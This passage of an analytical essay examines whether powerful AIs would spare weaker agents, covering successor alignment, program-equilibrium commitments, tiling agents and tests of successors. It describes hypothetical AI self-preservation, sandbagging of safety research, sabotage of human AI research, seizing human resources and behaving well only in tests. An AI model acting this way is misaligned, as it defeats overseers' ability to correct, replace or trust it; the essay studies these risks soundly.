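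An AI could use the same method to preserve its own goals. It would have an advantage over a human government because a stored copy of the AI already has its goals, so it would not have to translate them from a written constitution. But a copy is no more capable than the original, and the method's first step is to build an AGI with the right goal. The main dispute is whether an AI can give the right goal to a successor more capable than itself. If it makes a mistake in doing so, error correction will preserve the mistake too.

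*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an AI that tries to gain control of its successor. A company called OpenBrain wants its next model, Agent-5, to follow the company's written rules, the Spec. Its current model, Agent-4, has picked up other drives in training, such as succeeding at tasks and gaining influence. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on any safety research that might expose it. When it designs Agent-5, instead of copying its own tangled drives, it gives Agent-5 a simpler goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

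Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind shutdown, which is routine in research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence. Its plan combines concern for its goals with the direct protection a self-interested AI would want. The scenario adds little evidence that such a plan would work. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the task a difficult technical problem and stipulate that Agent-4 can solve it. An earlier succession in the story fails even though the Agent-3 copies try to make Agent-4 follow the Spec. They can't tell well enough whether they have succeeded, and the people in charge won't sacrifice enough capability for safety.

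### Whether one AI would become dominant

Loyal successors protect an AI only from its own lineage. A rival's lineage could still overtake it, so the AI would also need dominance to bring its exposure close to zero. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) suggested that a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might last forever. With no rivals, it could also wait rather than risk building an untrustworthy successor. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom noted that a singleton unsure of its stability might avoid technologies that threatened it.

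Assadi concedes that property law would not restrain such an AI, because a single dominant agent has nobody to coordinate with, but argues that one AI is unlikely to become so dominant so suddenly.

The usual route to sudden dominance is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software and the better software does the next round of research faster. Assadi relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work, but the AIs now work four times as fast, so they finish in half the time. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41 percent, and the next doubling of effort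 takes 41 percent longer.

Estimates of r are very noisy. Assadi considers the estimate from the chess program Stockfish the most reliable because it uses a continuous record of changes to the program. It is also the lowest. Research on soybean yields has an r below 1, while estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that r for AI has recently been above 1, but computing power and data were growing over the same period. An explosion would happen too fast for anyone to build many more chips, and the AIs would have to produce all their own data. They could discover new facts about chess that way, but not about geography. After allowing for these limits, Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5 to 10 percent.

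Assadi expects that without an intelligence explosion, AIs will join the human economy gradually because their skills are so uneven. In the essay, last edited in January 2026, Assadi notes that models which beat almost all professional programmers at competition problems still struggled to book flights and could not fully replace junior developers. Those examples are already dated, since AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

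The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* lends Assadi some support. This follow-up to *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind, because several companies were close to the lead at the start of 2026. But a month could be a long time, because Agent-4 in the original scenario makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

A gradual rise could also end in dominance. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, although he counted democratic world republics and universally accepted moral codes as singletons, as well as dominant AIs. If AIs first spend decades under shared property law, each has a reason to uphold that law as long as it might end up among the losers. An AI that has outgrown all the others and trusts its own successors no longer has that reason.

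## The case that verifiable commitments can replace the norm

An AI that is unsure of its successor's goals may still be able to bind the successor to leave it alone. The second form of the objection builds on the fact that a binding promise lowers the AI's exposure, p, just as a shared goal does. People rely on precedent and reputation because they cannot see in advance what others will do when breaking a promise would benefit them. AIs that can check each other's future conduct in advance may not need either. An AI that holds a reliable promise from every stronger agent has no selfish reason to set a good example.

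The promises do not have to be perfect. In the chain game, d × p × q was 0.60 for the AI with an exposure of 0.9, just above the 0.5 that sparing requires. Even promises that fail four times in five would lower its exposure to 0.72 and the product to 0.48. But the AI a hundred times as rich as all humans combined has an exposure threshold of about 1.5 percent, so it could drop the norm only if its promises failed at most about once in sixty times.

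### Binding a successor and binding a stranger

An AI that designs its own successor can build a constraint into it. Suppose the paperclip AI suspects that its successor will want staples. It can add a rule that the successor must never touch the old AI's thousand factories. This is a smaller task than passing on a whole goal, because the AI has only one rule to get right. The old AI also chooses the design, watches the training, and can hold back machines and money until the successor has passed its tests. But even one rule can have gaps. The successor could obey this one and still stop the factories from making paperclips by taking all the world's steel.

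A stronger AI that somebody else built is harder to bind to a commitment. The weaker AI had no say in its design, sees only what it chooses to show, and has to give it a reason to promise anything. The weaker AI therefore has to make a deal early, while the stronger one still needs something from it.

In the chain game, agent 5 could lend computing power to agent 6 before agent 6 becomes the stronger of the two, which will happen with or without the loan. Agent 6 would gain 2 points from the loan, and agent 5 would lose 1. After taking the loan, agent 6 would end up with 5 points if it exploited agent 5 and 4 if it spared it. Agent 5 foresees that it would be exploited and refuses to lend, so agent 6 exploits it without the loan and gets only 3 points. If agent 6 could bind itself to sparing agent 5, both would gain, since agent 6 would get 4 points instead of 3 and agent 5 would get 1 instead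 of 0.

This is a commitment problem, which Guive Assadi names as one of the two main obstacles to agreement in bargaining theory, even between fully rational parties. The other is private information, since a party may be unable to prove how strong it is without giving away a strategic advantage. An AI that lets others inspect its mind to show that it is honest may also show them how to defeat it.

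### Programs that read each other

Program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined in 2004, shows how readable code could solve a commitment problem. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program receives the other's source code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

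*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. When the players can't read each other's code, both defect.

Now suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 2. If one player switched to any other program, the opponent's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to earlier papers by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee.

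*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of CliqueBot makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. A successor more capable than its predecessor will differ from it by much more than a comment, so exact matching is of little use between generations.

Barasz and colleagues removed the need for identical code. Their program FairBot reads the other program's code, cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect, so no opponent can exploit it.

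Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove that "if S is provable, then S is true", the theorem guarantees that it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S is true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. They can do so even if they are written in different programming languages, and a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length also works if the limit is high enough.

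What a program does when it finds no proof matters a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues paired a version of FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other and leaves the length of every proof unchanged, so the two must act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and the other program loses at every limit on proof length. An AI dealing with a possible future superior therefore has to demand proof of good conduct, because failing to find proof of bad conduct doesn't protect it.

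Barasz and colleagues preferred a harsher program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it exploits any program that cooperates unconditionally. They defended this exploitation by comparing unconditional cooperators to cold viruses, which nobody feels they owe a favour. Such agents keep their agreements with one another but have no general habit of sparing others.

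### A proof that a weaker agent can check

A weaker agent may be unable to verify a stronger one, whose code could be too large or too subtle for it to understand. Rice's theorem, cited in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), implies that no procedure, however powerful, can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. Practical attempts have also gone badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

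But a promiser that wants others to trust it can choose a design that is easy to reason about and supply a proof that it will keep its promise. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding how every program will behave, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Finding a proof may take great skill, but checking one only requires confirming mechanically that each step follows from earlier ones.

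Duclaux and colleagues formalized their mathematical results on program games in Lean, a system that checks formal proofs. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. The researchers did not have to trust the agents or follow their reasoning, because Lean checked every theorem, but they did have to make sure that ten basic definitions meant what they intended. A weak AI could accept a proof from a much stronger one in the same way.

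A stronger agent that wanted to cheat on a promise to spare a weaker one would look for loopholes in the promise's definitions. Suppose it offers a proof that its robots will never enter the weaker AI's factories. The proof could be valid without ruling out cutting off the factories' power. It also covers only the program it describes. The stronger AI might run a different program, or build more robots that run a different one. Checking the proof would not reveal this, so the weaker AI would have to inspect the machines themselves.

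### Promises from neural networks

Today's AIs are neural networks, and nobody has a proof of what they will do. Assadi argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software. On this view, sharing weights would make promises more credible, but not perfectly so, and it might not even give AIs an advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. Lin and colleagues say networks are opaque because their weights are huge, unstructured lists of numbers, and because different lists can produce the same behaviour. Salib, who is more hopeful than Assadi about cooperation between AIs, concedes that exposing code helps only if the other AI can understand it.

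The comparison with brain scans seems too pessimistic, because an AI that has another's weights can run an exact copy of it in thousands of invented situations, which no brain scan allows. But Duclaux and colleagues formalize a weakness in such tests. They prove that if both players can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, being able to read each other's code makes no difference. The pure equilibria then have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

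Testing may not prevent that kind of swap. If the weaker AI sees only how the stronger one behaves in tests, the stronger one can behave well in them and differently elsewhere. The tests deter it only if it can't tell them from real situations. A promise to spare the weak has to be kept when the promiser no longer needs anyone, and a very capable AI would probably notice when that had really happened.

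Partial information can support some cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations in which eight simple programs received imperfect clues about which of the eight they were facing. When a program required a 50 percent probability that its opponent was worth cooperating with, full cooperation became an equilibrium once clues about behaviour removed 14 percent of the uncertainty. When it required 80 percent, the clues had to remove 48 percent. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. A real AI could not narrow its opponent down to a list of eight, but it makes sense that an agent would need more information when it has more to lose by trusting wrongly.

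Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to overcome this opacity by redesigning themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. They admit that this may be a lot of trouble, but think the benefits could be enormous because it would make so many new deals possible. The loan to agent 6 is a small example of such a deal. The opacity of today's networks is therefore weak evidence that AIs with the skill and motive to become readable would stay opaque. But the redesigned AI is itself a successor, so an AI that doesn't fully understand its own goals would have to be sure that the readable version still had them. The other party would also have to be sure that no unreadable version was still running.

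### Who enforces the promise

The rules of a program game enforce commitments, because nobody can replace a program after it is submitted and the programs' choices are final. Barasz and colleagues list the perfectly reliable exchange of source code among the artificial features of their setup. Outside the game, the strongest agent could keep its promise for years and then delete it from its code.

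The promiser's own motives are one possible safeguard. If a stronger AI really has keeping its word as a final goal, perhaps adopted to win partners' trust as Bostrom suggested, goal preservation protects the weaker AI, because the stronger one will resist any edit that would make it dishonest. The weaker AI then needs no power to punish a broken promise, but it does need to verify a goal inside a mind more capable than its own and be sure that the goal will survive in every later version.

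A treaty AI would be an outside enforcer that several AIs design together after agreeing on terms. Each party would examine its design, training and hardware, and together they would give it enough weapons, factories and computing power to defeat any party that broke the agreement, so none would have to trust the others' minds. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans could not safely take part, because they could not tell a sound design from one meant to cheat them.

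Assadi raises the same difficulty for the AIs. One party could plant a hidden flaw or back door during construction, and a less sophisticated party might lack the skill to help design the enforcer or inspect it. The weaker party could insist on a simple design with a proof attached, but the enforcer has to be simple enough for the weakest party to check and capable enough to restrain the strongest. Such a design is harder to find the more the parties differ in ability. The handover is also dangerous, because a party that disarms first is at the mercy of any that hasn't. Treaty AIs should therefore work best while the parties are nearly equal and each still has something to bargain with.

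An AI that nobody has built yet cannot sign a treaty. To protect its members from such AIs, a treaty AI would have to stop outsiders from building anything stronger than itself, or stay ahead of them by improving itself. If it succeeded, it would be a dominant AI. Its members' safety would then depend on its goals staying stable, and none of them would need to care how it treated outsiders.

Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans do, but argues that the reasoning behind property rights will still restrain them as long as they predict one another's behaviour partly from past conduct. This is persuasive for an AI with a great deal to lose, because promises that fail one time in twenty would leave it with a reason to care about precedent. A young AI with little property might give up the norm for promises far less reliable than that.

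### Language models reading each other's code

Researchers have begun to test how well language models can play such games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested twelve models on 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84 percent when they also replaced all remaining names with meaningless strings. Current models can probably do better. But the programs were short, and nobody had written them to fool a reader, as a dishonest promiser would.

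In a second experiment, Kimi K2 agents wrote programs to play against each other over ten stages. Before writing each new program, an agent could see its opponent's previous one, and the programs could read each other during play. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

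Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could establish themselves, but in a game of collecting coins on a grid, the pure score-maximisers took over. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the agents adapted to what they had seen in earlier stages. This resembles reputation more than verified commitment, and the agents could replace their programs at every stage.

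Glass's experiment is closer to the situation of an obsolete AI. A "dictator" reads a powerless recipient's strategy, written in ordinary English, and either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so a dictator who takes everything gains only about a fifth of what the recipient loses. For sharing to benefit the dictator, d × p × q has to exceed only 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the chain game.

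Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each of nine strategies would do in every pairing, and two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of its 81 decisions. The winner, Mirror, shared with exactly those recipients that would share with it. The strategy that always took came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. Chivalry, which treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares, came third. It is almost a protective norm that other agents can read. It shows that open strategies could raise the precedent effect, q, as well as lower exposure, because a stronger agent could read how an AI would treat the defenceless without waiting to see it.

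Chivalry did not usually last when Glass simulated populations in which successful strategies quickly became more common. In about 80 percent of 2,000 random starting mixtures, Chivalry and the unconditional sharers practically died out, leaving strategies that cooperated with one another. In the other 20 percent, Chivalry survived along with the sharers it protected. The exact split depends on which nine strategies Glass included. Every strategy also took both roles, so even the most exploited recipient got a turn as dictator. An AI that has become permanently weak would never get that turn, and Mirror would have no selfish reason to share with it.

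Some models will cooperate on much weaker evidence than readable code. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma was to them. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A stronger agent could easily cheat a model that relies on a meaningless number. A similarity score also gives little assurance to an AI whose main concern is that its successor will be different.

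The players in all these games know at least roughly what they are reading, but a model's goals are much harder to read. Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to determine what subgoals an AI had picked up in training. In late 2026, Duclaux and colleagues still saw a large gap between their small programs and language models, and hoped that research on the internal workings of networks would help close it. With present methods, two AIs could reasonably use a short program that holds a payment until both sides have delivered, or make a series of small deals in which neither loses much if the other cheats. But they could not inspect a more capable network and rule out that it would turn on them once it could do so safely.

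## Whether an AI can make its successors share its goals

The objection that a dominant AI can build loyal successors assumes that it can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody has a dependable way to do this for an AI more capable than its makers, and Salib argues that an AI designing its successor would have much the same trouble. If so, the AI's exposure, p, would stay well above zero, and one of the conditions for the precedent argument would again be met.

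### Bending and casting paperclips

Salib calls the original AI "AI1" and its more capable successor "AI2". AI1 seems to start with a large advantage over human engineers. People can't write down everything they value, but AI1's engineers trained it with an objective function, code that scored it by the number of paperclips it made. AI1 can train AI2 with the same code. It can also connect both systems to a single running copy, so that a paperclip from either one raises the same score and they don't compete for credit.

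But AI1 may not want what the code measures. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and many goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose AI1 earned its scores by bending wire and came to want bent metal for its own sake. AI2 is better at finding ways to score, discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is quicker, and comes to want cast ones. AI2 is an improvement by the code's measure but a disaster for AI1, because it will use the world's metal for paperclips that nobody has bent. AI1 would try to stop AI2, and AI2 would foresee this and have a reason to destroy AI1 first. Salib concludes that AI1 would do better not to build AI2.

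Researchers have seen this kind of error, which they call goal misgeneralization, in small systems. In one experiment, an AI in a simulated world needed a key to open each locked chest, and its objective function rewarded only opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half were useless.

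Salib expects very capable systems to also learn a goal other than the intended one. Many goals lead to the same behavior as the intended one during training, so the first rewards probably strengthen one of those instead, and later training builds on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. For example, a person can decide what to do first thing in the morning by thinking about food, but not by thinking about how many descendants they can expect to have.

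AI1 could write new code that rewards bending only if it knew that bending is what it wants. Its goals are spread over billions of numbers, which it may be no better at reading than people are. It might avoid this problem by judging AI2's work case by case and rewarding the results it likes, since it can recognise a good result without being able to define one. But AI2 might then learn to please AI1 without sharing its goals, and AI1 would be judging the plans of a mind more capable than its own.

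Salib considers the problem roughly as hard for AIs as for humans. That seems right for an AI about as good at this research as people are, but less convincing for a much better one, because it could run thousands of experiments on its own weights and practise on small successors before building a large one.

An AI wouldn't avoid the problem by changing itself gradually. When readers suggested gradual change on the Alignment Forum, Salib replied that the altered version might no longer share the original's goals, and would then want to keep its new ones. A backup would be little use if only the altered version could restore it but didn't want to. The AI might be able to detect the change just before it happened and stop, but Salib doubted it could do so without first learning to read the goals inside its own network.

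### Which ability comes first

An AI will hold back from building a successor only if it understands the danger and can't yet prevent it. Salib therefore considers the order in which an AI might become able to improve itself, recognise the risk from an improved AI, and align that AI. "Alignment" here means passing on the AI's own goals, whatever they are, so an AI that can do this is not necessarily any safer for humans.

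| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does | Danger to humans at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, awareness of risk, alignment | Improves for a time, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, awareness of risk | Improves to the limit without a pause | High |
| Awareness of risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
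| Awareness of risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it can both align and improve | Low |
| Alignment, awareness of risk, self-improvement | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, awareness of risk | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks AIs will most likely recognize the risk first, then learn to improve themselves, then learn to align their successors, because they should solve easier problems before harder ones. To see the danger, an AI only needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable agent might have different ones. Most people can follow that argument. Improving an AI takes the same understanding plus expertise in machine learning, which few people have. Alignment looks harder still, since there seem to be far more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is also loyal. Salib therefore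 predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

The prediction has not come true so far. Language models could already explain the risk in 2024, and they now do a growing share of the research that produces better models. This is weak evidence against Salib's reasoning, because the models don't decide whether that research continues. A more serious objection is that an AI may not need to understand its situation to improve. It could try many changes and keep the ones that raise its test scores, without considering what it might become. Salib allows for lucky improvements of this sort but expects deliberate research to be more reliable.

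If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, some of the orders that look dangerous would become likely. Salib finds this reassuring, because humans can already improve AI and would then probably solve alignment soon. But it weakens the precedent argument, because any AI that humans failed to align would learn to control its own successors early and have little use for a protective norm.

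### Declining to build a successor

The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion from an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Gans started from a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents take whatever they want from weaker ones, and added a paperclip AI with no strength of its own. In the model, an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power.

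Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 tonnes of paperclips a year from the metal it owns. A research AI could show it how to make 120 tonnes from the same metal. The research AI cannot seize anything, so it is safe to switch on. A power-seeking AI could seize all the world's metal, but it would also seize the paperclip AI's metal, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore switches on the researcher and leaves the power-seeker off. Gans proves that every AI without power-seeking goals will make this choice. Ordering the power-seeker to hand over its gains doesn't help, because the power-seeker can never be certain that it has enough power for the job, so it keeps spending resources on getting more.

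Humans lose nothing in this outcome, since an AI that can't seize resources has to trade for them. Gans suggests that AIs might gain more from the protection of property rights than from getting around them. The AI in the model respects property because it is too weak to do anything else, so this is not the precedent argument, though it sounds similar. In an earlier version of the model, the AI starts out stronger than every human and can use more resources. It takes everything, so its refusal to build a successor would not have protected anyone.

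The result also depends on the assumption that an AI improves by creating a separate agent. Gans acknowledges that an AI that could rewrite itself while staying committed to its original goals would have no reason to hold back, and leaves open whether that is possible. Salib considers the assumption too strong and argues instead that an AI has reason to hold back because alignment is difficult in general.

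A dominant AI can also lose little by delaying the construction of a successor. Suppose it makes 200 tonnes of paperclips a year, and a successor would make 1,000 tonnes if it shared the AI's goal and none if it didn't. If the AI has to decide once and for all, it should build the successor whenever the chance that it would share the goal is above 20 percent. But if the AI can wait, it may do better by waiting. Over a thousand years, a successor built today with a 50 percent chance of sharing the goal would produce 500,000 tonnes on average. If the AI first spent a century on alignment research and raised the chance to 95 percent, it could expect 875,000 tonnes.

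Salib's argument therefore gives the AI a reason to delay before it gives the AI any reason to spare humans. During that century no agent is stronger than the AI, and it could take the humans' laboratories and power stations to speed up its research. A protective norm becomes useful to the AI only if a successor it can't trust is coming anyway. That could happen if the AI has overestimated its own skill, or if someone else is building the successor.

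At present, humans build new AI models. Salib suggests that AIs able to improve themselves might try to stop people from building better models, by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code. Besides fearing misalignment, they would have reason to avoid being replaced, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that succeeded would reduce the risk to itself, but the only benefit to humans may be that a still more dangerous AI was not built.

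### Improvements that leave the goals alone

Critics have replied to Salib that an AI can become more capable without training a new mind, for example by moving the same program to faster chips. Salib accepts that this is fairly safe but says it might require building a semiconductor factory, which humans could notice. Salib also argues that running much faster can change an agent's priorities. A copy of a human brain running thousands of times faster would find ordinary people unbearably slow and might stop dealing with them.

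Neither point matters much to a dominant AI, because it doesn't need to hide a factory and its priorities can change without its final goals changing. But speed alone won't solve some problems, which limits this method. An AI could also run more copies of itself, although Salib warns that copies whose goals refer to themselves would compete with each other.

Another reply is that some goals are easier to pass on than others. An AI that wants only to maximise a number it can define precisely has less to specify and check than one that wants people to flourish. If this is right, the AIs best able to control their successors would tend to have the simplest goals, which probably leave humans out. But a short description doesn't solve the problem of bending and casting. "Make paperclips" is also short, and AI1 learned something else from it. The reply is stronger for an AI that no longer depends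 on training and can write a goal directly into a program it understands.

An AI might also accept only changes that it can prove safe. For example, it could replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one after proving that both always give the same result. A change that alters no output can't alter the goals the AI acts on. But a successor is valuable mostly because it will choose actions the old AI would never have thought of. The old AI would have to prove that those choices will be good without knowing what they are.

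### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves building agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats across generations like tiles on a floor.

An AI might act only when it can prove that an action is safe for its factories. Suppose it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs to prove in general that if the successor proves an action is safe, the action is safe. Because both use the same proof system, the AI would in effect be proving that its own proofs are trustworthy.

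Löb's theorem, which allowed two FairBots to cooperate, is an obstacle here. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can't prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove that statement. If an AI's proof system could prove this about its proofs of every statement, it could prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2 and that burning down the factory is safe.

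The AI can avoid the contradiction by giving its successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor would then have to give its own successor an even weaker one. Each generation could prove less than the one before, which is undesirable in a process meant to improve the AI.

Other researchers have looked for ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that remain consistent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

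Probabilities offer a more promising way around this problem. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Roughly speaking, if the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95 percent sure of a statement, it gives the statement a probability of at least 95 percent under that supposition, even if it considers the statement unlikely today. The exceptions are paradoxes, such as a statement which says that the future reasoner will give that same statement a probability below one half. A reasoner of this kind can trust its later beliefs without contradicting itself.

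An AI can trust its successor's beliefs without trusting its goals. AI1 and AI2 could agree on every fact about steel and still disagree about whether to bend it or cast it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, makes a similar distinction. An agent that relies on its future self has to trust that self to pursue its goals in ways the agent can't predict, while an agent that builds another agent faces more directly the problem of giving it those goals in the first place.

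*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. It counts one agent as trusting another if the first wouldn't choose to modify the second when given the chance. The simplest theorem concerns an ideal agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once. For every plan in which the agent alters itself, another plan leads to the same outward behaviour without the alteration. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, both plans do equally well, so the agent has no reason to alter itself. But as the paper acknowledges, this isn't really trust, because a single calculation has settled everything in advance.

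A second version of the agent makes each decision separately, and it can distrust its later self even though the two share a goal. In one example, the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 dollars if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self has less than a one-third chance of pressing green, it does better to press red, and it may end up with 5 dollars instead of 10.

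Demski and colleagues prove that this agent too has no reason to modify itself if such traps don't arise and several other conditions hold. One condition is that each modification can change only one future response. Another is that the agent knows how good its future choice will be without knowing what that choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results sketches and expect even improved versions to remain "woefully unrealistic". The theorems make it more plausible that a stable agent can exist, but they don't show how AI1 could build an AI2 that wants bent paperclips.

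### Testing successors

An AI that can't prove its successor is loyal can still test it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automated gates, which are tests that accept or reject each proposed new version of a program. It proves that if the programs can be of any kind and run for any length of time, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

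The proof constructs a program that defeats the gate. The program runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, so either decision is wrong. Keeping the gate secret makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists. Adding random choices to the gate doesn't help either if the gate has to be right at least two thirds of the time.

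An AI can protect its goals with an imperfect test of its successors, as long as the test never passes a disloyal one. It can reject some loyal ones. A test that passes only programs with a checkable proof of improvement meets this requirement. Moser and colleagues show that such a test will miss infinitely many real improvements, so progress will be slower, which an AI without rivals can tolerate. The AI would still have to define improvement precisely enough to prove things about it. AI1 couldn't do that, because it doesn't know that it wants bending.

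If tests have a time limit and the list of candidates is finite, a gate can be right every time about the score it measures, yet that score can be misleading over several rounds. Moser and colleagues give an example with ten tasks. The original program can solve all ten, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update speeds up one task and makes the program unable to solve another. After five updates the score has risen to 5, but the program can solve only five of the tasks, however long it runs. No program in the series is trying to deceive anyone. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. It is an open question how fast such losses could grow if whoever designs the updates adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

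### What current models pass on

Experiments show that one language model can influence another in ways that are hard to see. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a "teacher" model passed traits to a "student" through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. The researchers told the teacher, for example, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained the student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and could answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

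Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group found it in the even smaller Gemma-3-4B-it. An AI that generates its successor's training data might therefore pass on some of its traits without trying to or being able to describe them. That would help AI1, which couldn't read its own goals.

The effect may do little to help an AI pass its goals to a successor. The traits passed between models that shared the same base model, and a successor with a new design and much greater ability would probably not share its predecessor's. The title of the 2026 paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is correct, the effect may not carry over to the full training of a new model. A liking for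 cats is also much simpler to transmit than a goal that has to guide every decision a powerful agent makes.

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data written by an AI can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. An AI might use such data to undermine the goals that people want its successor to have. But making a model disloyal to its developers is easier than making it loyal to one particular AI, because there are many ways to be disloyal. The finding should also worry an AI that has to screen data from sources it doesn't trust.

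Developers have also had trouble aligning successor models. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's failure to align one successor delayed it by weeks, much as Salib's argument would imply for an AI in the same position.

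People still decide whether AI companies build successors, and today's models can't refuse to have one. If such a model cared about its goals, it would face a very high risk that its successor wouldn't share them. But it couldn't seize humans' property anyway, so its reasons for not doing so hardly matter. An AI powerful enough for those reasons to matter could probably also decide for itself when to build a successor, if it had no competitors.

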